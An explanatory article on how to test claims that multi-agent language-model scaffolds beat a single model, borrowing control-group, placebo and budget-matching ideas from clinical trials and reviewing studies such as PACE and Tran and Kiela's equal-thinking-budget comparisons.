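# Judging Claims That Multi-Agent Scaffolds Make AI Outputs Safer or Better

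## What does it mean to say that several agents are safer or better than one?

A multi-agent scaffold is a program that calls a language model several times on one task and passes the output of at least one call to another before giving its answer. Companies build research assistants and coding tools this way, and researchers have published many designs since 2023. The usual claim is that agents which plan, argue or check one another's work produce more accurate, more complete or less dangerous answers than a single model does. This claim is harder to test than it looks because a scaffold usually uses far more computation than the single model its makers compare it with, and extra computation helps a single model too.

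### From one call to several

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units about the size of a short word or a piece of a longer one. In a model call, a program sends the model a prompt and the model returns a reply. Providers charge by the token, so the number of tokens a system reads and writes is a fair first measure of its cost.

At each step, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software draws one. Because of this process, called sampling, the same question can get different answers on different tries.

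A 74-year-old woman on warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, might ask a model whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. A good answer advises against it because the two drugs together raise the risk of serious bleeding, names a safer painkiller, and tells her to confirm with her pharmacist or doctor. If the model is sampled five times, four answers might advise against ibuprofen while the fifth allows it for a few days. Choosing the most common answer is called self-consistency. Although this method uses five calls, it is not a multi-agent scaffold because no call receives another's output.

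The word "agent" has no settled meaning. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* reserves it for systems in which the model directs its own steps and tool use, and uses "workflow" for a fixed sequence of calls. Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, require planning behaviour, tools and a memory. Much of the research on multi-agent systems requires less. In the prompts that Tran and Kiela (2026) print in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, the debater is a model told to give its best answer, the critic is a model given an opponent's answer and told to find flaws and improve on it, and the judge is a model told to pick the better of two candidates. The same model can play all three roles. In this loose sense, an agent is a call or a series of calls with its own role instruction and its own view of the task. A single-agent baseline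 is one model that works without messages from other agents, with as many samples or as much thinking as the test allows.

### The main scaffolds

In a planner-and-workers setup, one agent divides the task and others carry out the parts. In the simplest version, which *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls plan-and-execute, one agent writes a plan and another follows it to answer. In larger versions, the planner decides during the run how many parts to create, assigns them to workers and merges the results. For the warfarin question, the planner might ask one worker which painkillers interact with warfarin, another which painkillers suit a 74-year-old, and a third which signs of bleeding the patient should watch for.

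*Multi-LLM-Agents Debate* (ICLR Blogposts) describes the typical debate procedure. Several agents each write a complete answer independently, then read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. The program then combines the final answers, often by majority vote. Suppose two agents advise against ibuprofen and one allows it. After a round of reading, the third may correct its answer or persuade the other two to change theirs. In an adversarial variant, one agent must argue for a position and another against it, and a judge rules on the transcript. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) distinguishes debate used to produce answers from debate used for oversight, in which a judge uses the competing arguments to assess answers it could not produce or verify unaided. Success at one of these uses is only weak evidence that debate will succeed at the other.

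Debate uses a lot of compute. With K agents and T rounds, it takes about K × T calls, and the calls in later rounds must also read what the other agents wrote. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) ran five agents for three rounds on multiple-choice exam questions and measured 19,571 tokens per question, compared with 874 for one independent sample. The fifteen calls therefore used as many tokens as about twenty-two independent samples.

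In a mixture-of-agents, several calls answer independently, with no back-and-forth, and one further call reads all their answers and writes a combined one. Some versions stack several of these layers. The combining call might keep the bleeding warning from one draft and the safer painkiller from another. The drafts can come from different models or from repeated samples of one model. Qian cites work in which repeated drafts from one strong model gave better results than drafts from a mix of models.

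In a writer-plus-reviewer scaffold, one agent writes a draft and another checks it against set criteria, then passes it, corrects it or sends it back. A reviewer with the information about warfarin would stop the draft that allows ibuprofen for a few days. Microsoft sells a scaffold of this type in the Researcher tool of Microsoft 365 Copilot. According to Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent*, a feature called Critique has OpenAI's GPT write a report and Anthropic's Claude review it before the user sees it.

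### A claim about a difference

"The scaffold is better" is a causal claim about two systems, even though it names only one. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes common guidelines for drug trials, defines a treatment effect in its *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019) as a comparison between the outcome of treatment and what would have happened to the same subjects under an alternative. Likewise, for the woman on warfarin, the scaffold's effect is the difference between the answer she got and the answer the other system would have given her, so it can't be measured until someone specifies the other system.

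Under the addendum, trial planners should specify the treatment and its alternative, the population of patients, the variable they will measure in each patient, and the summary they will use to compare the groups. In a test of scaffolds, these correspond to the two systems, the tasks, the outcome measured on each task, and a summary such as the share of answers with a serious error. The test also needs a limit on how many tokens or how much money each system may use, much as a drug trial fixes the dose.

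Microsoft's claims for Critique, which adds a reviewer to Researcher, show why the choice of comparison matters. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork Now Available in the Frontier Program* describes the tool as "significantly outperforming single-model approaches". On the company's blog, *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026) reports results on DRACO, a benchmark of 100 complex research tasks. Critique scored 7.0 points, or 13.88%, above Perplexity Deep Research, the best system in the paper that introduced the benchmark. The gap is large relative to its standard error of 1.90 points. But Perplexity Deep Research is another company's whole system rather than Researcher without the reviewer, and its score came from the earlier paper rather than a fresh run alongside Critique. The gap is therefore a difference between two products and cannot be credited to the reviewer.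 The Tech Outlook's *Microsoft introduces two new multi-model capabilities in Microsoft 365 Copilot's Researcher* reports that Critique also beat a single-model approach in all ten domains, which is much closer to a test of whether the reviewer helps. It is still unclear whether both approaches used the same amount of compute, which matters because a single model could also use a second pass to revise its own draft.

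Here is a vague claim of the common type, with a version that could turn out false:

The claim "Our multi-agent assistant gives safer medication advice" is too vague to test. A testable version is that a writer and a reviewer, both running on model M, make potentially serious errors in a smaller share of answers than model M does alone with the same number of tokens per question. Both systems answer the same 500 questions, which a hospital pharmacy picks at random from last year's patient enquiries. Pharmacists who do not know which system wrote an answer decide whether it contains an error. Dangerous advice, missing warnings and runs that end without an answer all count as errors.

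The longer version rules out several ways the claim could mislead. Both systems run on model M, so a stronger model can't explain any improvement. They answer real enquiries because exam questions may reward different abilities. Omissions are counted because a system could avoid all dangerous advice by saying almost nothing.

The clause about failed runs matters because the way an evaluator counts them can decide the result. In a test by ICLR Blogposts, a framework called AgentVerse running a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, got 13% of the questions right on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, compared with 43% for a plain call to the same model. The post attributes the low score to AgentVerse's strict formatting rules, which made the debate fail when an agent replied in an unexpected form. With GPT-4o-mini, AgentVerse scored 80%, compared with 65% for the plain call. An evaluator who left out the failed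 runs could have reported a quite different result for the small model.

The right comparison depends on the claim, and it does not always require equal budgets. A hospital choosing between two products at their list prices may reasonably want to know only which one makes fewer serious errors, whatever the cause. But a seller's claim that the reviewer makes the answers safer needs a comparison in which the reviewer is what differs. The choice of comparison can reverse the result. A debate may beat one quick answer but lose to a vote over several, as Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found in many published results.

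### Why before-and-after results mislead

Suppose a team runs its medication assistant as a single call and finds serious errors in 12% of answers. It then builds a pipeline with five calls, a longer prompt and a tool for looking up drug interactions, and the rate of serious errors falls to 6%. The team announces that collaboration between agents has halved the errors.

Four things changed at once: the amount of computation, the instructions, the tool, and whether agents read one another's work. Any one of them might account for the whole gain. The look-up tool alone could be enough to answer the warfarin question, since any such database lists the interaction with ibuprofen. A longer prompt might lead the model to ask what else the patient takes. A vote among five independent samples might have removed the occasional bad answer without any agent reading another's work. If months passed between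 the two measurements, the provider may also have updated the model, or patients may have begun to ask easier questions.

According to ICH's guideline on control groups (2000), which the FDA (2001) issued in the United States, a control group has one major purpose, which is to separate the outcomes a treatment caused from those with other causes, such as the natural course of the disease, the expectations of patients and observers, or other treatments. Language models have something like a natural course too. Qian points out that an answer can change simply because somebody asks the model again. This misleads teams that first try a new pipeline on the questions the old system got wrong. If the old system answers the warfarin question correctly four times in five, and the team happened to record a wrong answer, rerunning the old system would "fix" the error 80% of the time.

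The remedy is to change one thing and hold the rest constant, which studies do less often than one might expect. Kaesberg and colleagues criticize earlier debate studies for changing the rule for reaching a decision along with other settings. They kept the model and setup constant and changed only the rule. On MuSR, a set of long murder mysteries, agents that voted got 55% right on average, nearly double the 28% for agents that had to reach consensus. But the number of rounds also differed, averaging 3.38 for voting and 1.42 for consensus across all the tasks. This experiment alone could not show whether the extra rounds helped. They probably don't explain the gap, since more rounds before the vote slightly lowered accuracy in a separate test on another dataset.

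### What to borrow from clinical trials

A comparator is what the control group receives. ICH's *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998) recommends that an active comparator be a widely used therapy whose benefit earlier trials have clearly established. The equivalent for a scaffold is a single-agent baseline at full strength. A placebo arm keeps the form of the treatment but removes the supposed active ingredient. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi built one for debate by replacing the messages each agent receives from its peers with text of the same length about a different question.

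Randomisation assigns patients to treatments by chance, so the groups tend to be alike even in ways nobody measured. A company could do the same with live traffic by randomly assigning each incoming question to the scaffold or the single model. In a paired design, each subject receives both treatments, which removes differences between subjects from the comparison.

Blinding keeps people who could influence the result from knowing who received what. A pharmacist who knows that an answer has passed a reviewer may judge it more favorably. She should see the two answers without labels and, as far as possible, without layout differences that reveal their origin.

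The primary endpoint is the one outcome, named in advance, that decides whether the claim holds. Without it, a team can measure twelve qualities, find that one improved, and report only that one. ICH considers changing the primary endpoint after unblinding almost always unacceptable.

In medicine, adverse events are harms that appear during treatment, including unexpected ones. ICH advises against using a single score of overall usefulness as the main outcome, because two products can get the same score even when their benefits and harms differ widely. A reviewing agent also does harm when it deletes a correct warning or rejects a sound answer. ICLR Blogposts show these losses by separately counting the wrong answers each method corrects and the right answers it changes to wrong ones. The debate framework Multi-Persona tells one agent to contradict whatever its partner says. It sometimes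 corrected about as many answers as self-consistency did, but it often changed right answers to wrong ones.

### Where the analogy is loose

In a trial where each patient takes both drugs in turn, the main problem is carryover, because the first drug may still be acting when the second begins. ICH therefore recommends such trials only for chronic, stable conditions, with a long enough pause between treatments. An evaluator of AI systems can avoid this problem by giving the warfarin question to the scaffold and to the single model at the same time, each from a fresh start, so pairing should be the normal design here. Carryover can occur only if the systems share something persistent, such as a memory or a folder of files that one writes and the other reads.

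Tests of AI systems are also easy to repeat. Nobody can treat the same patient ten times from the same starting point, but anyone can run the same question ten times and see how much of a difference is due to random sampling. Those ten runs still cover only one question, so they do not show how the system would handle a patient on a different drug. Easy repetition also makes it practical to test the parts of a pipeline separately. The team with four changes could test them in combination, which ICH calls a factorial design and which would need up to sixteen groups of patients in medicine. Some combinations do not exist, because agents cannot exchange messages within a single call, but the rest might take an afternoon. A team could also use that afternoon to try forty versions of a scaffold and publish the best, a temptation that the price of a clinical trial mostly removes.

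The analogy between drug trials and tests of scaffolds is weakest over who bears the harm. A drug trial observes the people whom the treatment may injure, but a scaffold is tested on questions, and the woman with the sore knee is not part of the test. Her bleeding will show up in the data only if somebody has decided beforehand what a dangerous answer looks like and checked for it.

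## What should a multi-agent system be compared with?

A multi-agent scaffold should be compared with the best single-agent baseline that has the same total budget. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026), a theoretical study of when teams of agents outperform one, uses this standard. In practice nobody knows which single-agent baseline is best, so evaluators use a weaker one, and their choice limits what they can conclude.

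### Control groups in drug trials

ICH's *Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2000), known as E10, sorts control groups into five types. In four of them, the control patients receive a placebo, no treatment, a different dose of the drug being tested, or another active drug. The fifth, an external control, consists of patients from outside the trial, such as those a hospital treated in earlier years. The European Medicines Agency still lists E10 as the current version on its page *ICH E10 Choice of control group in clinical trials*.

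Each type has a rough counterpart in tests of scaffolds. An answer from the same model without a scaffold corresponds to no treatment. A single model that thinks longer or votes over several samples is an active control, because both methods often improve answers. Running that baseline at several budgets is like testing several doses of the control drug. A placebo keeps the exchange of messages but removes their useful content. A score copied from an older paper is an external control. Microsoft used one when it compared its Critique feature with Perplexity's published result. ICH would restrict external controls to treatments with a dramatic effect on a highly predictable disease, because nobody can be sure that the two groups were alike.

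E10's advice on dose also applies to scaffolds. When one drug looks worse than another, the reader should ask whether its dose was too low. If a new drug beats an under-dosed comparator, the result still shows that the new drug works, provided the comparator does no harm, but not that it is the better drug. Likewise, a multi-agent debate that beats one quick answer may still do worse than the same model given as much compute as the debate used.

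A tie between a scaffold and a strong baseline can also mislead. If both get 98% of easy questions right, the scaffold may add nothing, or the questions may have left no room for improvement. ICH calls a trial's ability to tell an effective treatment from a less effective one "assay sensitivity", and researchers usually check it with a three-arm trial: the new drug, an established drug and a placebo. An evaluator can similarly compare the scaffold, a strong single-agent baseline and a plain answer on the same questions. If the strong baseline beats the plain answer, the questions left room for improvement, so a scaffold's failure to beat the plain answer can't be explained by the questions being too easy.

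### From one quick answer to a range of budgets

The weakest control in common use is a single greedy answer, generated by taking the most probable token at every step instead of drawing one at random. It takes little compute and is easy to repeat. But if a scaffold beats it, the gain may come from extra tokens, extra samples or the messages between agents, and the comparison doesn't show which.

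Longer thinking is a stronger control. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the user can often limit how much they write. But telling a model to think longer does not guarantee that it will. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi prompted a small model without a thinking mode to reason at length, it used 1,120 tokens per question, slightly fewer than the 1,172 it used for its greedy answer.

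A vote over several samples can be stronger still, depending on how often the model is right. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each independent sample is right with probability p. A majority of three is then right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). If the model advises correctly on warfarin and ibuprofen 80% of the time, a vote over three samples is right 90% of the time and a vote over five 94%. If the model is right only 40% of the time, a vote over three is right only 35% of the time. Voting makes the model's more common answer even more likely, so it reduces errors only when the model is usually right.

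Votes also need answers that a program can count, and medication advice comes as free text. For free text, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's software picks the sample most similar to all the others on a fixed measure of text similarity. A more demanding control is a one-layer mixture-of-agents, in which one model call is given every agent's first draft. This is already a small multi-agent scaffold, so it cannot show what a single agent could do. It is still a good baseline for more elaborate systems, because agents that talk for several rounds should at least beat it.

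In self-review, a model rereads its own draft and revises it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi defines a thread as a series of calls in which each call reads only the task and that thread's own earlier outputs. A model that continues its own conversation, as in self-review, stays within one thread and counts as a single agent. A system is multi-agent if any call reads the output of a different thread. Self-review is therefore the natural control for a writer-plus-reviewer scaffold. Both write a draft, read it and respond to it, but in the scaffold the reader is a separate agent with its own instructions.

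Whether thinking, voting or self-review works best varies, so a careful evaluator tries more than one as the baseline. The evaluator should choose between them using separate questions, because picking the one that scores best on the test questions would inflate the baseline's score through luck.

These controls may use fewer tokens than the scaffold. A budget-matched arm is a control that gets the same token budget. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) compares two ways of working out value-added tax: a tuned single agent, and a group of workers under an orchestrator, an agent that assigns and coordinates their tasks. The researchers match the single agent's token budget to the orchestrated system's on separate development cases, then run both on the same 40 test cases, five times each. They chose which orchestrated version to compare before they saw the main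 results, so they could not pick a flattering one afterwards.

A comparison at one budget may not hold at others. In a sweep, the evaluator runs the baseline at many budgets and plots its best score at each cost. *AgentBalance* (2025), which presents a method for designing cheaper multi-agent systems, plots a similar curve by running rival systems, whose agents all share one model, on each of 14 models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families. The best of these results form the curve that the new method is meant to beat. The study also compares scores under four limits on token cost and four limits on delay. The same curve drawn from single-agent baselines would let a buyer see whether a multi-agent system scores higher than a single agent at the buyer's own budget.

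### The PACE method

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's PACE, short for Parity-Aware Compute Evaluation, turns these ideas into a procedure. The evaluator records six resources for both systems:

- thinking tokens
- total tokens, including everything the agents read
- money
- delay
- the number of independent samples
- the number of calls to outside tools or verifiers

PACE leaves unmeasured resources blank rather than counting them as zero. It compares resources one at a time and never adds them up, because there is no agreed rate for converting seconds into dollars.

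PACE then sorts the comparison into one of four categories according to the baseline.

| Category | Single-agent baseline | What the comparison leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A | One greedy answer | Whether extra samples or tokens explain the gain |
| B | Two or more samples combined without communication, with no resource verified as equal | Whether one system spent more |
| C | A baseline under the same limit on a named resource | What happens on other resources or at other limits |
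| D | A curve of baseline accuracy over a range of budgets | Whether resources outside the curve, or the content of the messages, made the difference |

These letters indicate what the evaluator matched, not how strong the baselines are. A vote over forty samples falls in category B if nobody checked how much compute it used, but it may be much harder to beat than a category C baseline that is allowed very little compute.

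Under PACE's core rule, a scaffold earns credit for a gain only if it beats a baseline that used at least as much of the declared resource. If a baseline used no more of that resource than the scaffold and did as well or better, that result rules out a gain.

The second half of the rule holds because a budget is an upper limit. Suppose a single-agent vote that uses 3,000 tokens matches a debate that uses 8,400. A single agent allowed 8,400 tokens could stop after 3,000, so the best single-agent result at the larger budget must be at least as good as the debate's. The first half is needed because a scaffold that beats a baseline using fewer tokens may have won only because it used more. Even a gain at an equal budget shows only that the scaffold beat the baseline tested, since another single-agent method with the same budget might do better.

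Every debate also has a built-in control. The agents answer independently in the opening round, so their answers are ordinary samples. An evaluator who has saved these answers can take a vote among them and compare the result with the debate's final answer. This requires no new model calls, and the vote uses only some of the calls the debate made. If the vote does as well as the final answer, the discussion did not improve the result.

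### How many samples cost as much as a debate?

In an equal-token comparison, the vote draws enough samples to use as many tokens as the debate. If the prompt has c tokens and each answer has ℓ, one sample uses c + ℓ tokens. A debate with K agents and T rounds makes KT calls, each of which processes the prompt and generates an answer, so it uses KT(c + ℓ) tokens.

From the second round on, each agent also reads what the other K − 1 agents wrote in the previous round, which adds (K − 1)ℓ tokens per agent per round. Across K agents and T − 1 such rounds, this adds (T − 1)K(K − 1)ℓ tokens in total.

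Dividing the sum of the two parts by the cost of one sample gives the number of samples that use as many tokens as the debate:

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r, where r = ℓ / (c + ℓ)

The ratio r is the answer's share of a sample's tokens.

Suppose a debate has three agents, two rounds, a 600-token prompt and 400-token answers. One sample uses 1,000 tokens, and r, the answer's share of those tokens, is 0.4. The debate's six calls use 6,000 tokens, plus another 2,400 because each agent reads the other two agents' answers in the second round. The total is 8,400 tokens, the same as 8.4 samples.

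Nobody can draw four tenths of a sample, but the directional rule makes that harmless. An evaluator who wants to credit the debate runs nine samples, and one who wants to rule a gain out runs eight or fewer. If the debate gets 80% of answers right, some invented results for the vote would lead to these verdicts:

| Baseline | Tokens | Vote right | Verdict on the debate |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Vote over 3 samples | 3,000 | 76% | Undecided, since the vote had less to spend |
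| Vote over 3 samples | 3,000 | 81% | No gain |
| Vote over 9 samples | 9,000 | 77% | A gain over this baseline |
| Vote over 9 samples | 9,000 | 81% | Undecided, since the vote had slightly more to spend |

The verdicts are based on the percentages alone. A real test also needs an uncertainty interval around each difference, because a one-point gap on a few hundred questions may be due to chance.

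The number of tokens a debate uses grows quickly with its size. Five agents debating for three rounds, with prompts and answers of the same lengths, use as many tokens as 31 samples. If each agent rereads all messages from every earlier round, including its own, they use as many as 45 samples. A longer prompt reduces the debate's token use relative to that of a single sample. If the three agents each read a 9,600-token patient record and write 400 tokens, r falls to 0.04 and the two-round debate uses only as many tokens as 6.24 samples, because the messages are short compared with the record.

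The formula assumes that all answers are the same length, that they are passed on in full, and that the final vote uses no tokens. A judge model that picks the winner would add tokens. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi therefore treats the result as a way to plan the test and recommends counting the tokens each system actually used.

The same way of counting tokens works for a reviewer. A writer reads the 600-token prompt and produces a 400-token draft, which uses 1,000 tokens. A reviewer then reads its own 600-token prompt and the draft, and writes a 400-token corrected version, which uses another 1,400. The total of 2,400 is less than three samples use. Self-review uses about the same number, because the model has to reread the prompt and its own draft before it revises.

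### A placebo for messages

Even when budgets are equal, agents in a debate might change their answers because they answer again or because they read a longer prompt, whatever the messages contain. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's placebo arm tests this by replacing the messages with ones about a different question, while keeping the same agents, rounds and tool permissions. For example, an agent considering warfarin and ibuprofen might receive two answers about storing insulin. The program cuts or repeats the borrowed text to match the length in characters of the message it replaces.

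Suppose a real debate is right 80% of the time, a placebo debate with irrelevant messages 74%, and a vote with the same budget 78%. Relevant messages then raise accuracy by six points over irrelevant ones, and the debate beats the vote by two. If the vote were right 83% of the time, the messages would still add six points, but the debate would be three points worse than the vote. A claim that discussion helps therefore requires the debate to beat both the placebo, to show that the content of the messages helped, and the vote, to show that debating was better than voting on the same budget.

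The placebo may not be inert, because text about insulin could distract an agent and make the real debate look good by comparison. Drug researchers have the same problem with skin creams, where the base that carries the drug can itself help or irritate the skin. When the base may do harm, ICH suggests adding an untreated group to show the combined effect of drug and base. Here, the budget-matched vote serves as the untreated group.

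Matching messages by length in characters also doesn't guarantee equal token use. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment, the placebo debate used 2% fewer tokens than the real one on exam questions, but 48% more on a synthetic task with evidence split among the agents. Every question in the synthetic task had the same four candidate names, so the borrowed messages could still steer an agent towards one of the options. A better placebo would match the real debate's token count and borrow messages from questions with different possible answers. For a scaffold with a writer and a reviewer, an evaluator could use comments on somebody else's draft as the placebo.

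### The same tools, prompts and verifiers

A scaffold may come with extra tools, longer prompts and a verifier, which is a program that checks an answer against something outside the model. If only the scaffold has these extras, the comparison tests their effect together with the effect of using multiple agents. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's audit of published comparisons includes a multi-agent system that scored 96.51%, against 57.0% for a vote among answers from a single model. The audit attributes the gap to specialised tools and verifiers that the single model apparently did not have.

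Both systems should have the drug-interaction database, so that they differ only in the added agents. This is similar to what ICH calls an add-on study, in which all patients receive the standard treatment and some, chosen at random, also receive the new drug. If the scaffold has a verifier, the single model should have the same verifier and a way to use it. For example, a model can write several programs, check each with a programmer's test suite, and submit one that passes. A scaffold whose agents revise code after failed tests should have to outperform this baseline. If the scaffold mixes models from different companies, it should be compared with a vote over the same models, and also with the best of them working alone at equal cost.

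Prompts are harder to equalise, as a study of headaches shows. *Orchestrator multi-agent clinical decision support system for secondary headache diagnosis* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold built to find red flags, which are signs that a headache may come from a dangerous condition such as meningitis. An orchestrator reads the case and passes it to up to seven specialist agents, one for each red flag. The single-agent baseline looks for all seven in one step.

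The researchers tested both designs with two prompts, a brief question and a longer text with definitions and criteria from clinical guidelines. They used five models and 90 cases that two headache specialists had labelled. The score was F1, which combines the share of reported flags that are correct with the share of true flags that the system finds, and has a maximum of 1. The gains below are the scaffold's F1 minus the single call's F1.

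| Model | Brief prompt: single call | Brief prompt: scaffold | Gain | Guideline prompt: single call | Guideline prompt: scaffold | Gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen-30b | 0.542 | 0.563 | +0.021 | 0.495 | 0.605 | +0.110 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 0.474 | 0.469 | −0.005 | 0.459 | 0.568 | +0.109 |
| Qwen-14b | 0.568 | 0.530 | −0.038 | 0.556 | 0.603 | +0.047 |
| Qwen-8b | 0.557 | 0.376 | −0.181 | 0.520 | 0.594 | +0.074 |
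| Llama-3.1-8b | 0.530 | 0.408 | −0.122 | 0.508 | 0.519 | +0.011 |

For Qwen-30b, the scaffold's gain is about five times as large under the guideline prompt as under the brief one. For Qwen-14b, the gain is negative under the brief prompt and positive under the guideline prompt, and it also changes sign for the three smaller or differently built models. A team that tested only one prompt could have reported in good faith that the scaffold helps or that it hurts, depending on which prompt they chose.

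A comparison can still be unfair when both designs get the same prompt. The guideline prompt made the single call worse for every model, so part of the scaffold's gain under that prompt comes from a weaker baseline. If each design gets its better prompt, the scaffold's gain is 0.063 for Qwen-30b and 0.035 for Qwen-14b. Llama-3.1-8b does better without the scaffold by 0.011, although the abstract says that the scaffold with the guideline prompt came first across models. A fair comparison would give both designs the same medical information and equal tuning effort, and would choose each design's prompt on cases outside the test set.

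The best-prompt comparison still favours the scaffold for four models out of five. But the scaffold could make eight or more calls where the baseline made one, and Wu and colleagues did not match the two budgets. They suggest that a single call may struggle to use the long guideline text. A simple control could test this: ask the model about each red flag in a separate call, with only the criteria for that flag, and collect the positive answers. No call would receive another's output. If this control performed as well as the scaffold, the benefit would come from dividing the question, and the orchestrator would be unnecessary.

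### Money, delay and tokens can disagree

A sceptic can object that no two systems have truly equal budgets. In the example above, the debate and 8.4 independent samples use the same number of tokens, but the debate reads 6,000 and writes 2,400, whereas the samples read 5,040 and write 3,360. If a provider charges five times as much for writing a token as for reading one, the samples cost 21% more than the debate, which costs the same as only 6.9 samples. A debate that scored between a vote over seven samples and a vote over eight would then show a gain at equal cost but not at equal tokens. Discounts for prompts the provider has recently processed would change these figures again.

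Delay gives yet another ranking. The samples can all run at once and finish in about the time of one answer. The debate takes about twice as long, because the second round has to wait for the first. One long chain of thought with the same number of tokens may be slowest, since the model has to write it token by token. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* allows any unit of budget that can be added up across calls. Elapsed time can't be added up this way when calls run in parallel, so an evaluator has to say whether "delay" means the total time of all calls or the wait until the answer arrives.

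Even tokens can be hard to count. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela found that the provider's token counts were unreliable and that the visible text did not grow in proportion to the requested budget. At a requested budget of 10,000 thinking tokens, a single agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 275 visible words on average, while a sequence of calls to the same model wrote 569. They matched the systems on requested budget, the one quantity they could control.

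Because of these difficulties, a claim of "equal compute" is meaningless unless the evaluator says which resource is equal. Ideally, it is the one that limits the people who will use the system, and the evaluator must also report the others. A hospital that pays by the token and can wait a minute may care most about money, while an emergency line may care most about delay. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found that none of nine published studies controlled delay, so those studies cannot show whether parallel agents reach a given accuracy sooner.

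The objection also matters more for claims of a gain than for findings of no gain. To show a gain that holds across several resources at once, a study must give the baseline at least as much of each, which can be awkward to arrange. Ruling out a gain can be much easier. Voting over a debate's opening answers uses fewer tokens, costs less and finishes earlier than the full debate, so if the vote does as well, there is no need to decide how to weigh tokens, dollars and seconds against each other.

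## Do the gains survive when a single model gets the same compute?

The gains mostly do not survive when a single model gets the same compute, although one study found small gains at equal run time. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang and colleagues, 2024) was an early comparison of reasoning methods at matched budgets. Tran and Kiela summarise it as finding that many elaborate prompting and search strategies failed to beat simpler ones. *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested five published debate methods on nine benchmarks with four models, using about six model calls per question. No debate method beat chain-of-thought, in which one model writes out its reasoning before answering, by a statistically significant margin in more than 20% of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. The same methods did better than a model told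 simply to answer in 34 of 45 comparisons with GPT-4o-mini, so earlier papers that used this weak baseline could report gains in good faith. Some of the shortfall against chain-of-thought may come from prompts, because each debate method ran on its inventors' code.

### Equal thinking budgets

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela gave single-agent and multi-agent systems the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model writes while reasoning, excluding the prompt and final answer. They tested six limits between 100 and 10,000 tokens on models from three families: Qwen3, a version of DeepSeek-R1, and Gemini 2.5 (Flash and Pro). The questions came from FRAMES and MuSiQue and require chaining several facts. For example, one might ask which river runs through the birthplace of a film's director. A judge model checked each reply against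 the known answer.

The single agent could spend the whole budget in one call. Five scaffolds divided it among several:

- In the sequential scaffold, a planner splits the question into steps, workers complete them in order, and a last call combines the results.
- In the subtask scaffold, workers solve separate parts of the question in parallel.
- In the roles scaffold, two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic all read the full question.
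- In the debate, two agents answer and then criticise each other.
- In the ensemble, several workers answer independently and a judge picks one answer.

The table shows the average percentage of right answers over the eight combinations of model and question set.

| Thinking budget | Single agent | Sequential | Subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
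| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 39.6 | 41.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

At 100 tokens most scaffolds beat the single agent, but Tran and Kiela point out that no system produces useful reasoning with so few tokens. From 500 tokens up, the single agent has the highest average. By 5,000 tokens, its lead over the best scaffold is less than one point.

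Tran and Kiela conclude that above 100 tokens a single agent was always the best system or statistically tied with the best. Their tables contain at least two exceptions, both with Gemini 2.5 Pro. On FRAMES at 500 tokens, the sequential scaffold and debate each got 66.0% right, while the single agent got 60.0%. On MuSiQue at 10,000 tokens, debate got 45.8% and the single agent got 42.8%. The second exception is doubtful because debate's printed confidence interval, 46.1% to 47.7%, doesn't include its score.

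Tran and Kiela's main comparison, the sequential scaffold, is also a questionable example of a multi-agent system. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi classes it as a single agent that refines its own work. Debate is a better test of whether communication helps. On the averages above, debate scored 8.0 points higher than the single agent at 100 tokens and 0.6 to 3.0 points lower at every larger budget.

The single agent and the sequential scaffold sometimes failed on different questions. In a test on 1,175 MuSiQue questions, using Gemini 2.5 Flash with 1,000 thinking tokens, the single agent correctly answered 124 that the scaffold got wrong, and the scaffold correctly answered 72 that the single agent got wrong. While reasoning, the scaffold considered about twice as many people, places and things as the single agent did. This sometimes led it to an answer the single agent never reached, but at other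 times it strayed from the question. On 23 of the 124 questions that only the single agent got right, the scaffold wrote down the right answer while reasoning and then gave a different one.

### Requested and actual thinking

Tran and Kiela could match the Gemini systems only on the number of thinking tokens they requested, which can differ widely from the number the model uses. When they requested 10,000 tokens from Gemini 2.5 Flash on MuSiQue, the provider reported an average of 1,687 thinking tokens for the single agent, but the visible reasoning came to only about 359. That was barely more than the 354 or so visible tokens they got when they requested 1,000. The provider may be counting reasoning that users never see.

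The sequential scaffold's longer visible reasoning probably comes from its several calls, since the model starts a new piece of reasoning in each one. A scaffold could therefore beat a single agent at the same nominal budget just because it gets the model to reason more.

To check this, Tran and Kiela wrote a second prompt to make the single agent list ambiguities in the question, propose interpretations and choose one before answering. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a 10,000-token budget, this raised the single agent's MuSiQue score from 33.8% to 36.9%, above the 35.4% for debate. The prompt did not help every model, and it lowered Qwen3's score from 27.1% to 24.8%.

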